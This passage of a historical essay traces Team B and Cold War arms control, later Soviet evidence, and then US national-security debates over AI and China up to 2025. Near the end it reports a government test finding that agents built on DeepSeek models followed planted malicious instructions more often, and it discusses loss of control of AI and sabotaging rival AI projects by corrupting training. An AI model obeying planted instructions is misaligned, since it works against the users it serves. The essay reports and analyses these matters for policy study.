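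The ABM Treaty of 1972 became part of the same fight. Weinberger hired a lawyer who concluded that it allowed the testing of new technologies such as lasers. Nitze had resisted this broader reading but accepted it in 1985 after studying a classified history of the negotiations, though he still thought it unwise to act on it. Reagan's directive that October likewise claimed the legal right to the broader reading, while the administration went on observing the traditional one. After the Democrats won the Senate in 1986, Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin defended the traditional reading to protect the Senate's authority over treaties. Nunn had been one of the sceptics whom Carter had to win over on SALT II, so the treaty's defenders now included people from outside the old arms-control community.

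### A treaty Reagan opposed and mostly observed

Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but in 1982 he said the United States would do nothing to undercut existing agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. The decision disappointed the CPD, according to Vaisse. Perle, by then an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1985 that continuing to honour the SALT agreements was a great mistake.

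The limits on launchers, which Nitze and Rostow had said would not restrain Moscow, suited the administration in practice. The Joint Chiefs knew that the Soviet Union had open production lines and could add missiles quickly, whereas most American programmes were years from completion. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer bind the United States, and that November the Air Force exceeded the limit by putting another bomber with cruise missiles into service. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired by then. The CPD had kept SALT II from becoming law, but both countries kept to its main limits for most of the period it was meant to cover.

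### Nitze's walk in the woods

Nitze first sought a compromise over the missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO had decided to answer the Soviet SS-20s by deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles, while offering to negotiate. Reagan's opening position in November 1981, which Perle had done much to shape, was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its comparable missiles. Many arms controllers thought Perle had chosen terms that Moscow was certain to refuse.

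In July 1982, on a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva, Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads (225 warheads in total), and each American launcher would carry four cruise missiles (300 in total). The United States would give up the Pershing II, the missile that most worried Moscow because it could arrive within minutes. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

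Washington and Moscow both rejected the package. Perle and Weinberger objected to trading away the Pershing II while Moscow kept some of its fast ballistic missiles. Their objection had some merit by Nitze's own standards, since he had spent years complaining about unequal ballistic forces. But Nitze had concluded that an imperfect deal might be better than none, which is close to what Warnke had told senators in 1977. Reagan still kept Nitze on as negotiator. The first American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

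### The INF Treaty and the end of the alliance

The talks resumed in 1985 with Nitze as Shultz's adviser. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he argued through most of a night with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, until Akhromeyev accepted equal ceilings for both sides instead of equal cuts from unequal forces. The two sides also came close to agreeing to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Early in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on these missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases.

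The terms were essentially the zero option. Its supporters could fairly claim that the arms controllers had been wrong to call it unachievable. The arms controllers could answer that the agreement was the kind of negotiated limit that much of the CPD had disparaged for a decade, and that it had the strictest verification yet.

The treaty divided the former opponents of SALT II. Nitze worked to get the new treaty through the Senate. The CPD, which he had helped to found, doubted that ratifying it was wise, and in 1988 it again kept a record of each senator's position. Other conservatives accused Nitze of planning to trade SDI for a further agreement, citing a meeting he had hosted at his Maryland farm with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Pipes had once made a similar criticism of American scientists who held private talks with Soviet colleagues. The Senate approved the treaty in May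 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

Nitze wanted a larger agreement on long-range weapons. By early 1988 the two sides had settled on 6,000 warheads each. The warheads on the heaviest Soviet missiles would fall from 3,080 to 1,540, and Soviet throw-weight would be cut in half, while the United States would not have to reduce its own. Nitze had been seeking such a reduction since 1969. When he pressed Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about the treaty that summer, Crowe asked him, "what kind of pot are you smoking, Paul?" The Chiefs thought there was too little time to finish it under Reagan.

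These terms are awkward for Nitze's case against SALT II. In 1977 he had told Carter that Moscow would not accept deep cuts in throw-weight until the United States had rearmed. Yet in October 1984, after four years of Reagan's build-up, he told a colleague that the Soviet Union still had nuclear superiority and that "nothing had fundamentally changed". In May 1987 he described the balance as adverse and unlikely to improve that century. Either he was underrating what the build-up had achieved, or Soviet leaders were offering the cuts for reasons other than the nuclear balance. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the finished treaty in 1991, based on the framework that Nitze and Akhromeyev had worked out in December 1987.

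## What Soviet records and later estimates showed, 1983 onwards

When the Senate committee divided over Team B in 1978, nobody had the evidence to decide whether the panel was right about the Soviet Union. Much of that evidence came out over the next thirty years. In 1983, American analysts revised their figures for Soviet military spending, and the CIA (1989) compared its old missile forecasts with what the Soviet Union had built. Around the time of the Soviet collapse, officers and weapons designers began talking to American researchers, and some of their papers reached American archives.

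### The spending revision

For several years the CIA believed that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Officials under Carter and Reagan used the figure to argue that the United States was spending too little. In an April 1981 survey of Soviet military power, the CIA still assumed growth of about 4 per cent. It expected the Soviet economy to grow half as fast, and warned that the military's share of national output could rise from about an eighth to more than a sixth by 1990.

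A year later the agency's analysts revised their estimate, finding that spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all, according to Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Between 1976 and 1982, spending would have risen by 30 per cent at a growth rate of 4.5 per cent a year, but by only 13 per cent at 2 per cent.

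The CIA gave the new figures to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in 1983, with little publicity. The administration was then asking Congress and NATO governments for larger defence budgets, and according to Garthoff, Weinberger stopped mentioning the subject. William Casey, a former CPD member, was running the CIA, so the revision is hard to attribute to leaders who wanted to think well of Moscow.

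The revision counts against Team B's view that the economy would not hold back Soviet strategic forces. The slowdown began around the year of Team B's report, which called the Soviet national product "large and expanding". In its 1981 survey, the CIA estimated that national product grew by a little over 1 per cent a year in 1979 and 1980, the worst result for any two years since the Second World War.

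But the new figures do not show that economic trouble caused the slowdown. When the CIA reviewed its forecasts in 1989, it found that Soviet weapons had arrived later than expected because some programmes had serious and expensive technical problems, Moscow had slowed others to stay within arms agreements, and analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted. Spending that grows slowly from a high level also stays high, and a government that buys the same quantity of weapons every year still ends up with newer forces.

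### Team B's claims about weapons

Garthoff made the fullest comparison of Team B's claims with later evidence. He was not neutral. He had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and served on the SALT I delegation, and in 1978 he had criticized in print how writers such as Pipes inferred Soviet intentions. But most of his points about weapons are easy to check, because they concern whether the Soviet Union built particular weapons.

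| Subject | Claim by the outside panels in 1976 | Official view | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, probably able to serve against the United States as well as Europe and China | Mainly for Europe and China | 235 by 1984, with training and bases for Europe and Asia | Team B wrong on numbers, CIA right on the main role |
| Mobile missiles | The SS-16 force might grow large, and SS-20s might become ICBMs | The SS-16 programme would stay small | No SS-16s deployed and no SS-20s converted | CIA closer |
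| Finding submarines | New detection systems might already be at sea | Little potential in the open ocean for ten years | Still unable to locate submarines there in 1981 | CIA right |
| Missile defence | A mobile system was coming | Research was continuing | No mobile system | Team B wrong |
| Civil defence | A large programme that could keep casualties acceptable | Could not prevent massive casualties | A large programme, but 15 to 85 million immediate deaths | Team B right on size, wrong on effect |
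| Missile accuracy (technical panel) | The estimates underrated Soviet guidance | CEP of about 470 metres | CEP of 650–700 metres | Both too high, the panel more so |
| Economy | No real limit on strategic forces | Cost held programmes back | Spending growth of about 2 per cent a year from 1976 | CIA closer, though the cause is uncertain |

The Backfire forecast is the error that critics cite most often. Team B's report forecast that 500 of the bombers would be built. Later American writers put the number at 235, though Garthoff does not cite a Soviet production record for it. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, gives 235 as the number deployed, not the number built. It also describes the forecast as 500 intercontinental bombers, which overstates Team B's view that the aircraft could fly either intercontinental or regional missions. Even with these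 caveats, the forecast was about twice the reported figure.

Part of the shortfall may be due to a promise that Team B could not have foreseen. In 1979 Brezhnev promised to build no more than 30 Backfires a year. Seven years at that rate would produce 210 aircraft, or about 235 including those already flying in 1976. Reaching 500 by early 1984 would have taken roughly twice that rate. The factories might never have built more than 30 a year anyway, in which case the promise changed nothing. But if it did hold production down, it also counts against Team B's argument that arms agreements barely affected what Moscow built.

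Team B had better grounds for its worry about the SS-16 than the outcome suggests. Podvig found in the Soviet papers that planners in the mid-1970s wanted about 260 of these mobile missiles by 1985. They gave up the plan because the missile was unsatisfactory, and agreed during the SALT II talks to eliminate it. The force stayed small, as the drafters of the estimate had predicted.

The same papers bear on an argument between Brzezinski and Nitze about whether SALT II would stop a Soviet mobile missile. The treaty stopped the SS-16, but the Soviet Union began work on another, the SS-25, in 1977 and deployed it from 1985, so Nitze was right that Moscow meant to have such weapons.

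The official estimate of December 1976 conceded that the Soviet civil defence programme was "more extensive and better developed than we had previously understood". CIA analysts had begun re-examining the subject before Team B complained. They later calculated what the shelters and evacuation plans would achieve, and the estimate issued in March 1980 gave their results.

| Soviet preparation before an attack | Immediate casualties | Of whom killed |
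|---|---|---|
| Little or none | about 120 million | 85 million |
| City shelters full | about 100 million | 60 million |
| City shelters full and cities evacuated | about 40 million | 15 million |

The best case is close to the estimate in the Soviet manual that Team B had cited. The manual put losses at 5 to 8 per cent of the urban population, which implied 8 to 13 million of the country's roughly 160 million city dwellers. But the best case required the government to evacuate its cities beforehand, which would have taken days and warned Washington. The figures also excluded later deaths, and the analysts expected the figures to rise during the 1980s. By 1981 there was shelter for nearly all political leaders and most key workers, but for only about 10 per cent of urban residents.

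Some entries on Garthoff's list are warnings that something might happen, and a warning can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. If Team B had correctly judged five unrelated developments to be 30 per cent likely each, there would still have been about a one in six chance that none of them would happen. Team B rarely gave probabilities, so we cannot test its warnings this way. Its corrections to the estimates count more heavily against it, because nearly all of them made the Soviet threat look larger and most of those that can be checked against later evidence were mistaken.

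### The official analysts' own errors

Wohlstetter had based his case about underestimation on the published statements of defence secretaries. The National Intelligence Estimates, which have since become public, show that the intelligence agencies made the same mistake in the 1960s. Garthoff lists their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers.

| Year of estimate | Date forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
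|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The agencies had badly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the missile gap, then underestimated it for years. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figure, expected no more than 900 launchers by 1970. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the drafters expected Moscow to stop at a few hundred when the United States, which also said it wanted only to deter, was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

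Team B was therefore right about the estimates of the 1960s, and right that mirror-imaging had spoiled some of them. Garthoff adds an example the critics had missed. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not America. It deployed 709. American analysts regarded these regions as "peripheral", but Soviet planners had hostile bases on their borders. Garthoff thinks the same American preoccupation with intercontinental war later led the Air Force to misjudge the Backfire bomber, and the criticism applies to Team B too.

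By the time Team B met, however, the error had reversed. In the 1989 review, the CIA found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its missiles and bombers. In 1975, for example, the agencies predicted that it would replace more than 90 per cent of them within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. Even their lowest projections were too high. Of 17 weapon systems whose arrival they had predicted since 1970, ten entered service later than forecast, six on time and one early.

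Bombers were an extreme case, as the new Soviet heavy bomber that the agencies in 1972 expected by 1978 appeared in 1988. Warhead forecasts looked better for a while, because the actual totals fell within the projected range from 1970 to 1977. In the mid-1970s this was partly luck, since Soviet submarine missiles carried about twice as many warheads as analysts expected, which made up for new missiles that had not arrived. From 1978 to 1985, according to Garthoff, even the low end of the range was above the actual number.

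The CIA traced much of this to one bad assumption. Its analysts had failed to foresee the rapid Soviet missile deployments of the late 1960s and then assumed they would continue at the same pace, but the Soviet Union never built missiles that fast again.

Team B did not cause these overestimates, the first of which came two years before it met. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect on the estimates, except to make some statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encourage the military intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it. He attributes the later mistakes about missile accuracy to Soviet flight tests that went better than expected. Still, Team B told the agencies to be more pessimistic when their forecasts of new Soviet weapons were already too high.

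However, Team B's proposal for regular reviews of past estimates might have exposed the problem. The CIA's reviewers recommended nearly the same thing in 1989, when they proposed comparing each year's forecast with all those of the past decade. They explained that analysts who only adjust last year's figures can miss an error that has been building up for years. If the agencies had started independent reviews of this kind in 1976, the results would probably have embarrassed both Team B and its opponents.

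### What Soviet officers and designers said

Evidence about missiles cannot show what Soviet leaders thought the missiles were for. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, paid a contractor, BDM, to interview the people who had planned them. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compares their answers with what American officials had believed at the time. John Hines, the senior author, also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), so the two works are not independent.

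The team interviewed 21 former Soviet officials, officers and analysts. They included Marshal Akhromeyev, who had negotiated with Nitze at Reykjavik; General Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff; and Vitalii Tsygichko, who had built mathematical models of a war in Europe. Others had worked in the missile industry, among them Vitalii Kataev, whose papers Podvig later used. The team also interviewed seven Americans, including Schlesinger, Brown, Brzezinski and Iklé.

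Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the interview study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the interviews, the Soviet leadership accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces served to deter. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 concluded that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1972 Brezhnev attended an exercise in which officers told him that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

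From the interviews, Hines and his colleagues found that Moscow had sought superiority rather than parity, especially in numbers of ICBMs, as many Americans believed. The former officials attributed this to fear. They thought the United States was trying to stay ahead, and nearly all had believed that it was preparing a first strike. Soviet analysts had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together with little overhead protection. They concluded that Washington did not expect the missiles to survive an attack and so must mean to fire them first.

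That inference closely resembles Team B's reasoning about Soviet shelters. In both cases analysts saw something real and chose the most threatening explanation. The Soviet analysts were also mirror-imaging, since they assumed that Americans who wanted only to retaliate would have protected their silos better.

Hines and his colleagues also thought Americans had misunderstood who decided how many missiles the Soviet Union built. Brezhnev was often ill after the early 1970s, and by their account the heads of the missile industry made these decisions in his place. Factories delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and design bureaus produced several missiles for the same job. When officials suggested cutting production, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs. If this is right, Team B attributed to strategy a buildup that resulted partly from bargaining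 between factories and ministries.

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment and had commissioned the study, was not fully persuaded by this part. Podvig reached a similar view from documents. He found that Moscow had approved three types of multiple-warhead missile largely to satisfy the bureaus that designed them. But his main source was the papers of Kataev, who was also one of Hines's witnesses, so the two findings are not fully independent.

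The testimony has weaknesses. The witnesses spoke after the Soviet Union had lost the Cold War, about events up to 25 years earlier, and they had reason to present themselves as cautious. Army officers could blame the industrialists for the size of the arsenal. The record is also uneven, since Danilevich and Tsygichko fill nearly half of its pages. The witnesses contradicted one another on at least one important matter. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had abandoned work on a system that would launch missiles automatically after a nuclear attack, whereas others said it had deployed one for use in a crisis.

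Hines and his colleagues accepted that memory is selective but thought interviews could explain why people had made decisions, which documents rarely do. That is fair, but people are also most likely to justify themselves when they explain their decisions afterwards. The testimony is more convincing on specific matters, such as the 1968 study, than on whether Soviet aims were generally peaceful.

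### Preparing for a nuclear war, winning one and starting one

Soviet planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war, as Team B had insisted. In a passage reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B criticised the estimates for treating deterrence as an alternative to a war-fighting capability, because it thought the two were complementary. The interviews support Team B on this point. The witnesses said that Soviet forces deterred an attack by being able to respond to one, and that the General Staff had to plan for nuclear weapons in Europe even though it saw little military use for them.

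Podvig's documents show that Soviet planners were preparing to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Around 1970, officials and officers argued so fiercely about missiles that people called the dispute the "small civil war". One side wanted to keep the existing vulnerable missiles, which were useful only if the Soviet Union fired first. The other side, which won, wanted missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Soviet engineers then strengthened silos, tested electronics against radiation, and built guidance systems that could work after a nuclear explosion nearby. In the late 1970s they were also developing a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but the government did not deploy it.

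Much of this evidence fits more than one purpose, because a country that wanted to fight a long nuclear war would also protect its missiles. The Soviet decision not to use the guided warhead is stronger evidence of intent, because a government planning to destroy American silos needed accuracy above all, and the warhead would have improved it.

The testimony goes against Team B on whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Team B had suggested in its report that if deterrence failed, the Russians might "seriously believe" they could fight and win. In the late 1970s Pipes argued that in the Soviet view the better-prepared country could win and remain a viable society. The witnesses said that official ideology claimed the country could survive, but that nobody in the leadership believed it. By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

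This also explains how Pipes could read Soviet doctrine correctly and still misjudge the leaders. Team B had assumed that a Communist government could not teach its officials something very different from what it believed, but according to the witnesses, the Soviet government did. Officers had to write about victory because Marxist-Leninist ideology required socialism to win, while their superiors were being told in secret studies that neither side could win. Those studies could have been used to test Team B's thesis directly, but we know of the 1968 study mainly from people who remembered it. Garthoff thinks the answer is clear in retrospect but concedes that nobody can fully settle the question.

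There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders meant to start a nuclear war. They did consider pre-emption, which meant firing first once they saw the other side preparing to fire. In the 1960s Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, and other commanders wanted to be able to do this because they doubted that their missiles would survive an American attack. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin would not allow discussion of it. Pre-emption never became official doctrine, but it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American war plans also allowed for a pre-emptive strike on clear warning of a Soviet attack.

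The witnesses claimed that the Soviet Union never intended to use nuclear weapons first, which makes sense only if pre-emption counts as a reply. The distinction between pre-emption and first use would have meant little to Americans if Moscow had misread their preparations. Hines and his colleagues thought American officials had come to underrate this danger and might, in a crisis, have taken steps that provoked a Soviet strike. So although American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, they were too relaxed about the risk of pre-emption.

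Team B also expected Moscow to grow bolder as it grew stronger, and in the second half of the 1970s it did. The CIA's 1981 survey describes Soviet support for Cuban troops in Angola and Ethiopia and then the invasion of Afghanistan, the first use of Soviet ground forces outside the Soviet bloc. But the direct challenge to vital Western interests that Team B thought possible by about 1986 never came. In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on special alert for a surprise American attack, and its alarm peaked in late 1983, which suggests that Soviet leaders did not think the nuclear balance had made it safe to act more aggressively.

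### How each side keeps score

Garthoff concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved to be wrong". Anne Hessing Cahn worked at ACDA from 1977 to 1980 and wrote a history of the episode, *Killing Détente* (1998). She said that "all of it was fantasy" and that the specific allegations about weapons, taken one at a time, were all wrong. In an article quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, she also attributed the exercise to conservatives "determined to bury détente".

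Pipes never accepted this. In 2003 he said Team B had "dealt with one problem only", whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that later evidence had completely proved that it did. Derek Leebaert of Georgetown University admitted in *The Fifty Year Wound* (2002) that Team B had made mistakes, but wrote that Russian sources showed it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues".

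Garthoff and Cahn reach the opposite verdict from Pipes and Leebaert largely because they judge different parts of Team B's work, and each focuses on the part that favours their own position. Garthoff and Cahn mostly assess its weapons forecasts, where it did badly, while Pipes and Leebaert assess its reading of military doctrine, where it did well.

Pipes's version of the question is too easy, because almost any Soviet strategy would have differed from the American one, even a purely defensive strategy that relied on large land-based missiles. Betts argued that Pipes was also comparing Soviet war plans with what Americans said in public about MAD. Team B used its papers on Soviet weapons to support its account of Soviet aims, so the errors in those papers weaken that account.

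In a 1986 television interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*), Pipes described his main theme more broadly, saying that the Soviet Union "basically strives for global hegemony" by political and economic as well as military means. Nuclear records can neither confirm nor refute a claim that broad, because Soviet leaders might have wanted to dominate the world and still have known that a nuclear war would destroy them.

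Cahn's verdict is too sweeping in the other direction. Team B was right that the civil defence programme was large and that the drafters had neglected it, and Soviet planners really had wanted hundreds of SS-16s. Counting only Team B's mistakes leaves out those of the official analysts, who also predicted far more new weapons than the Soviet Union built. Garthoff records those errors in detail, but writers who quote his remark about Team B usually omit them.

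The State Department's intelligence bureau, dissenting in the 1976 estimate, took a view that has lasted better than Team A's or Team B's. It did not think Soviet leaders saw a war-winning posture as a practical goal in the foreseeable future, and it called their civil defence a "prudent hedge". It also doubted that they expected the nuclear balance to change enough over the next ten years to greatly affect their behaviour. Senator Wallop's complaint that the estimates confined dissenters to footnotes was about the Air Force, but it applies at least as well to the State Department.

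## National-security experts and the AI race with China, 2018 to 2026

The AI safety network entered government in 2023, faster than most expert groups do. Until then it had been a small community that worried mainly that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians wanted advice on such systems, and this community had been studying their dangers for years. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

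That October President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The same week Britain held an international summit on AI safety, which China attended, and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. The head of AI safety at the American institute, which was part of the Commerce Department, was Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release.

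The network now had the main features of Haas's epistemic community, including posts in government. Some critics thought it had gained this position with a donor's money. Politico reported in 2023 that staff at RAND had helped to draft Biden's order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, but he had also run a research agency for the intelligence services and served on the commission that did most to present AI as a contest with China. His background makes it hard to treat the safety network and the national-security experts as two opposing camps, as one could with Warnke's supporters and the CPD.

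### The commission and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It urged the government to spend far more on research, bring AI into the armed forces by 2025, and keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's.

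The commissioners' case went beyond weapons. They expected AI to make every part of a country's economy and armed forces more effective, so a country that fell behind would be weaker in all of them. They also thought the leading country would set the technical standards and political habits that came with the technology. They feared that China would export its surveillance methods, and pointed to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

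In the same report, the commission took some dangers of AI seriously. It called for better testing of military systems, and it asked Washington to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But it opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission, and their companies stood to sell the government much of what the commission recommended. This gave the commission a more direct commercial interest than the CPD's founding board had. That is a reason to check its spending proposals against other evidence, though it does not make the commission wrong about China.

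When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and several of the staff moved there. He modelled it on a 1950s project that Nelson Rockefeller sponsored and Henry Kissinger directed. That project's defence report, published in January 1958 during the alarm after Sputnik, urged higher military spending. Washington think tanks supplied more of the people and the detailed proposals. Matheny had founded one of the most influential, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, with money from Open Philanthropy.

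The Committee on the Present Danger: China, which shares its name with the earlier committee, began work in March 2019 with Frank Gaffney as vice-chairman. Gaffney had worked for Senator Jackson and then for Perle at the Pentagon, so he was a personal link to the critics of the 1970s. The committee argued that the United States could not live safely alongside a China under Communist rule, and it campaigned mainly on espionage, political influence and American investment in Chinese companies. AI came up at most as one Chinese technology among several, and the committee is not known for any proposal on testing or regulating advanced systems. Despite its name and Gaffney's career, it had far less influence on the AI debate than Schmidt's organisations.

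### Building faster and holding China back

People who talk about winning the race with China can want different policies. Some mainly want the United States to move faster by building more power stations and data centres, imposing fewer rules on AI companies, and speeding up military purchases. Others mainly want to slow China down by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The two aims conflict when an American company wants to sell chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for research in the United States. Supporters of restrictions replied that each chip sold to China adds to a rival's computing power. The Biden administration sided with them in October 2022 by limiting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A month earlier, the national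 security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

Many in the safety network supported the restrictions. They reasoned that a country far ahead has time to stop and test a dangerous system, while one that is barely ahead will fear losing its place. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay in which he also called for much stricter security at AI laboratories. The argument depends on the leading country being willing to use its lead to be cautious. It could equally use the lead to get further ahead, and export controls do not prevent that.

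Safety researchers have less in common with those who want to build faster, but both groups want to protect models from theft, and military buyers also need reliable systems. The two groups disagree over whether the government should be able to delay a model that an American company is ready to release. Investors who funded campaigns against such powers, and people who tried to override state laws, cited the race with China but had other motives too.

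In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further than Schmidt's commission had. It recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that could match or exceed people at most mental work. A few months later Schmidt co-wrote a paper explaining why such a programme might be dangerous.

### Deterrence by sabotage

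*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought the safety network and the national-security experts together as co-authors. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared data for AI developers and had military contracts. In January 2025, Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

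The paper deals with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that if one country rushes to build it and loses control, everyone is in danger. If the country keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave its rivals defenceless. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could corrupt the model's training, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Since each government knows the others can do this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD.

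Their examples of what a superintelligence might achieve would have been familiar to Team B. They include a "transparent ocean", in which a country could find its enemy's missile submarines, and a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike, either of which could end MAD.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments make mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) more stable by telling one another how they would respond to particular steps, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. It also proposes tracking advanced chips much as governments track uranium, to limit terrorists' access to AI, and building more chip factories in the United States. The plan accepts that the United States is competing with China, as Schmidt's commission did, and that people could lose control of AI, as the safety network did. It also relies on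 the arms controllers' idea that rivals are safer when each remains vulnerable to the other.

The comparison with MAD has a serious weakness. Under MAD a country can wait until it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and the threat becomes useless if it waits too long. That is closer to the Soviet idea of pre-emption than to assured destruction. The paper acknowledges that pursuing a breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes", which is the kind of pressure the arms controllers had tried to remove.

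A government would also need to know when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually, and a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that rivals might not see the decisive moment coming, and that sabotage might delay a project only briefly. A company can keep copies of its model elsewhere and rent other computers. Governments might then have to choose between a cyberattack that achieves little and a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country.

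Defenders of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague thresholds, and that an uncertain threat can still make a government cautious. The paper lists escalation thresholds and surveillance of rival projects among the hardest problems. But it is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", the summary says that the world is approaching it, and the introduction says only that it could emerge. This matters because a government that wrongly believed its rivals were deterred might take risks it would otherwise avoid. MAIM is more useful as a warning against a secret race for monopoly than as an account of how the United States and China behave.

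### A new remit for the institute

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with companies to test their systems for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden faults in them, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

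The change removed the word "safety" from the centre's name but kept much of its technical work. That September, the centre published its first large comparison, which tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This is a normal safety test, and the result may well be right. But the centre now had a duty to promote American AI, so outside researchers needed to be able to repeat its comparisons.

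The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title began "Winning the Race", followed the same pattern. Most of it concerned removing rules, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. It also gave the centre the task of examining the most advanced models for national-security risks, supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and proposed ways to check where exported chips ended up. Safety researchers could welcome those parts, but companies no longer had a legal duty to report, and the government had therefore lost its right to know about a dangerous model if the developer chose not to disclose it.

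The treatment of the AI institute partly resembles Nixon's changes at ACDA in 1973. In both cases an administration weakened an office that the experts regarded as theirs. But the AI institute was less than two years old and had not helped produce a treaty. Its successor also kept doing the tests, whereas ACDA lost its place in the negotiations.

### The dialogue with Beijing

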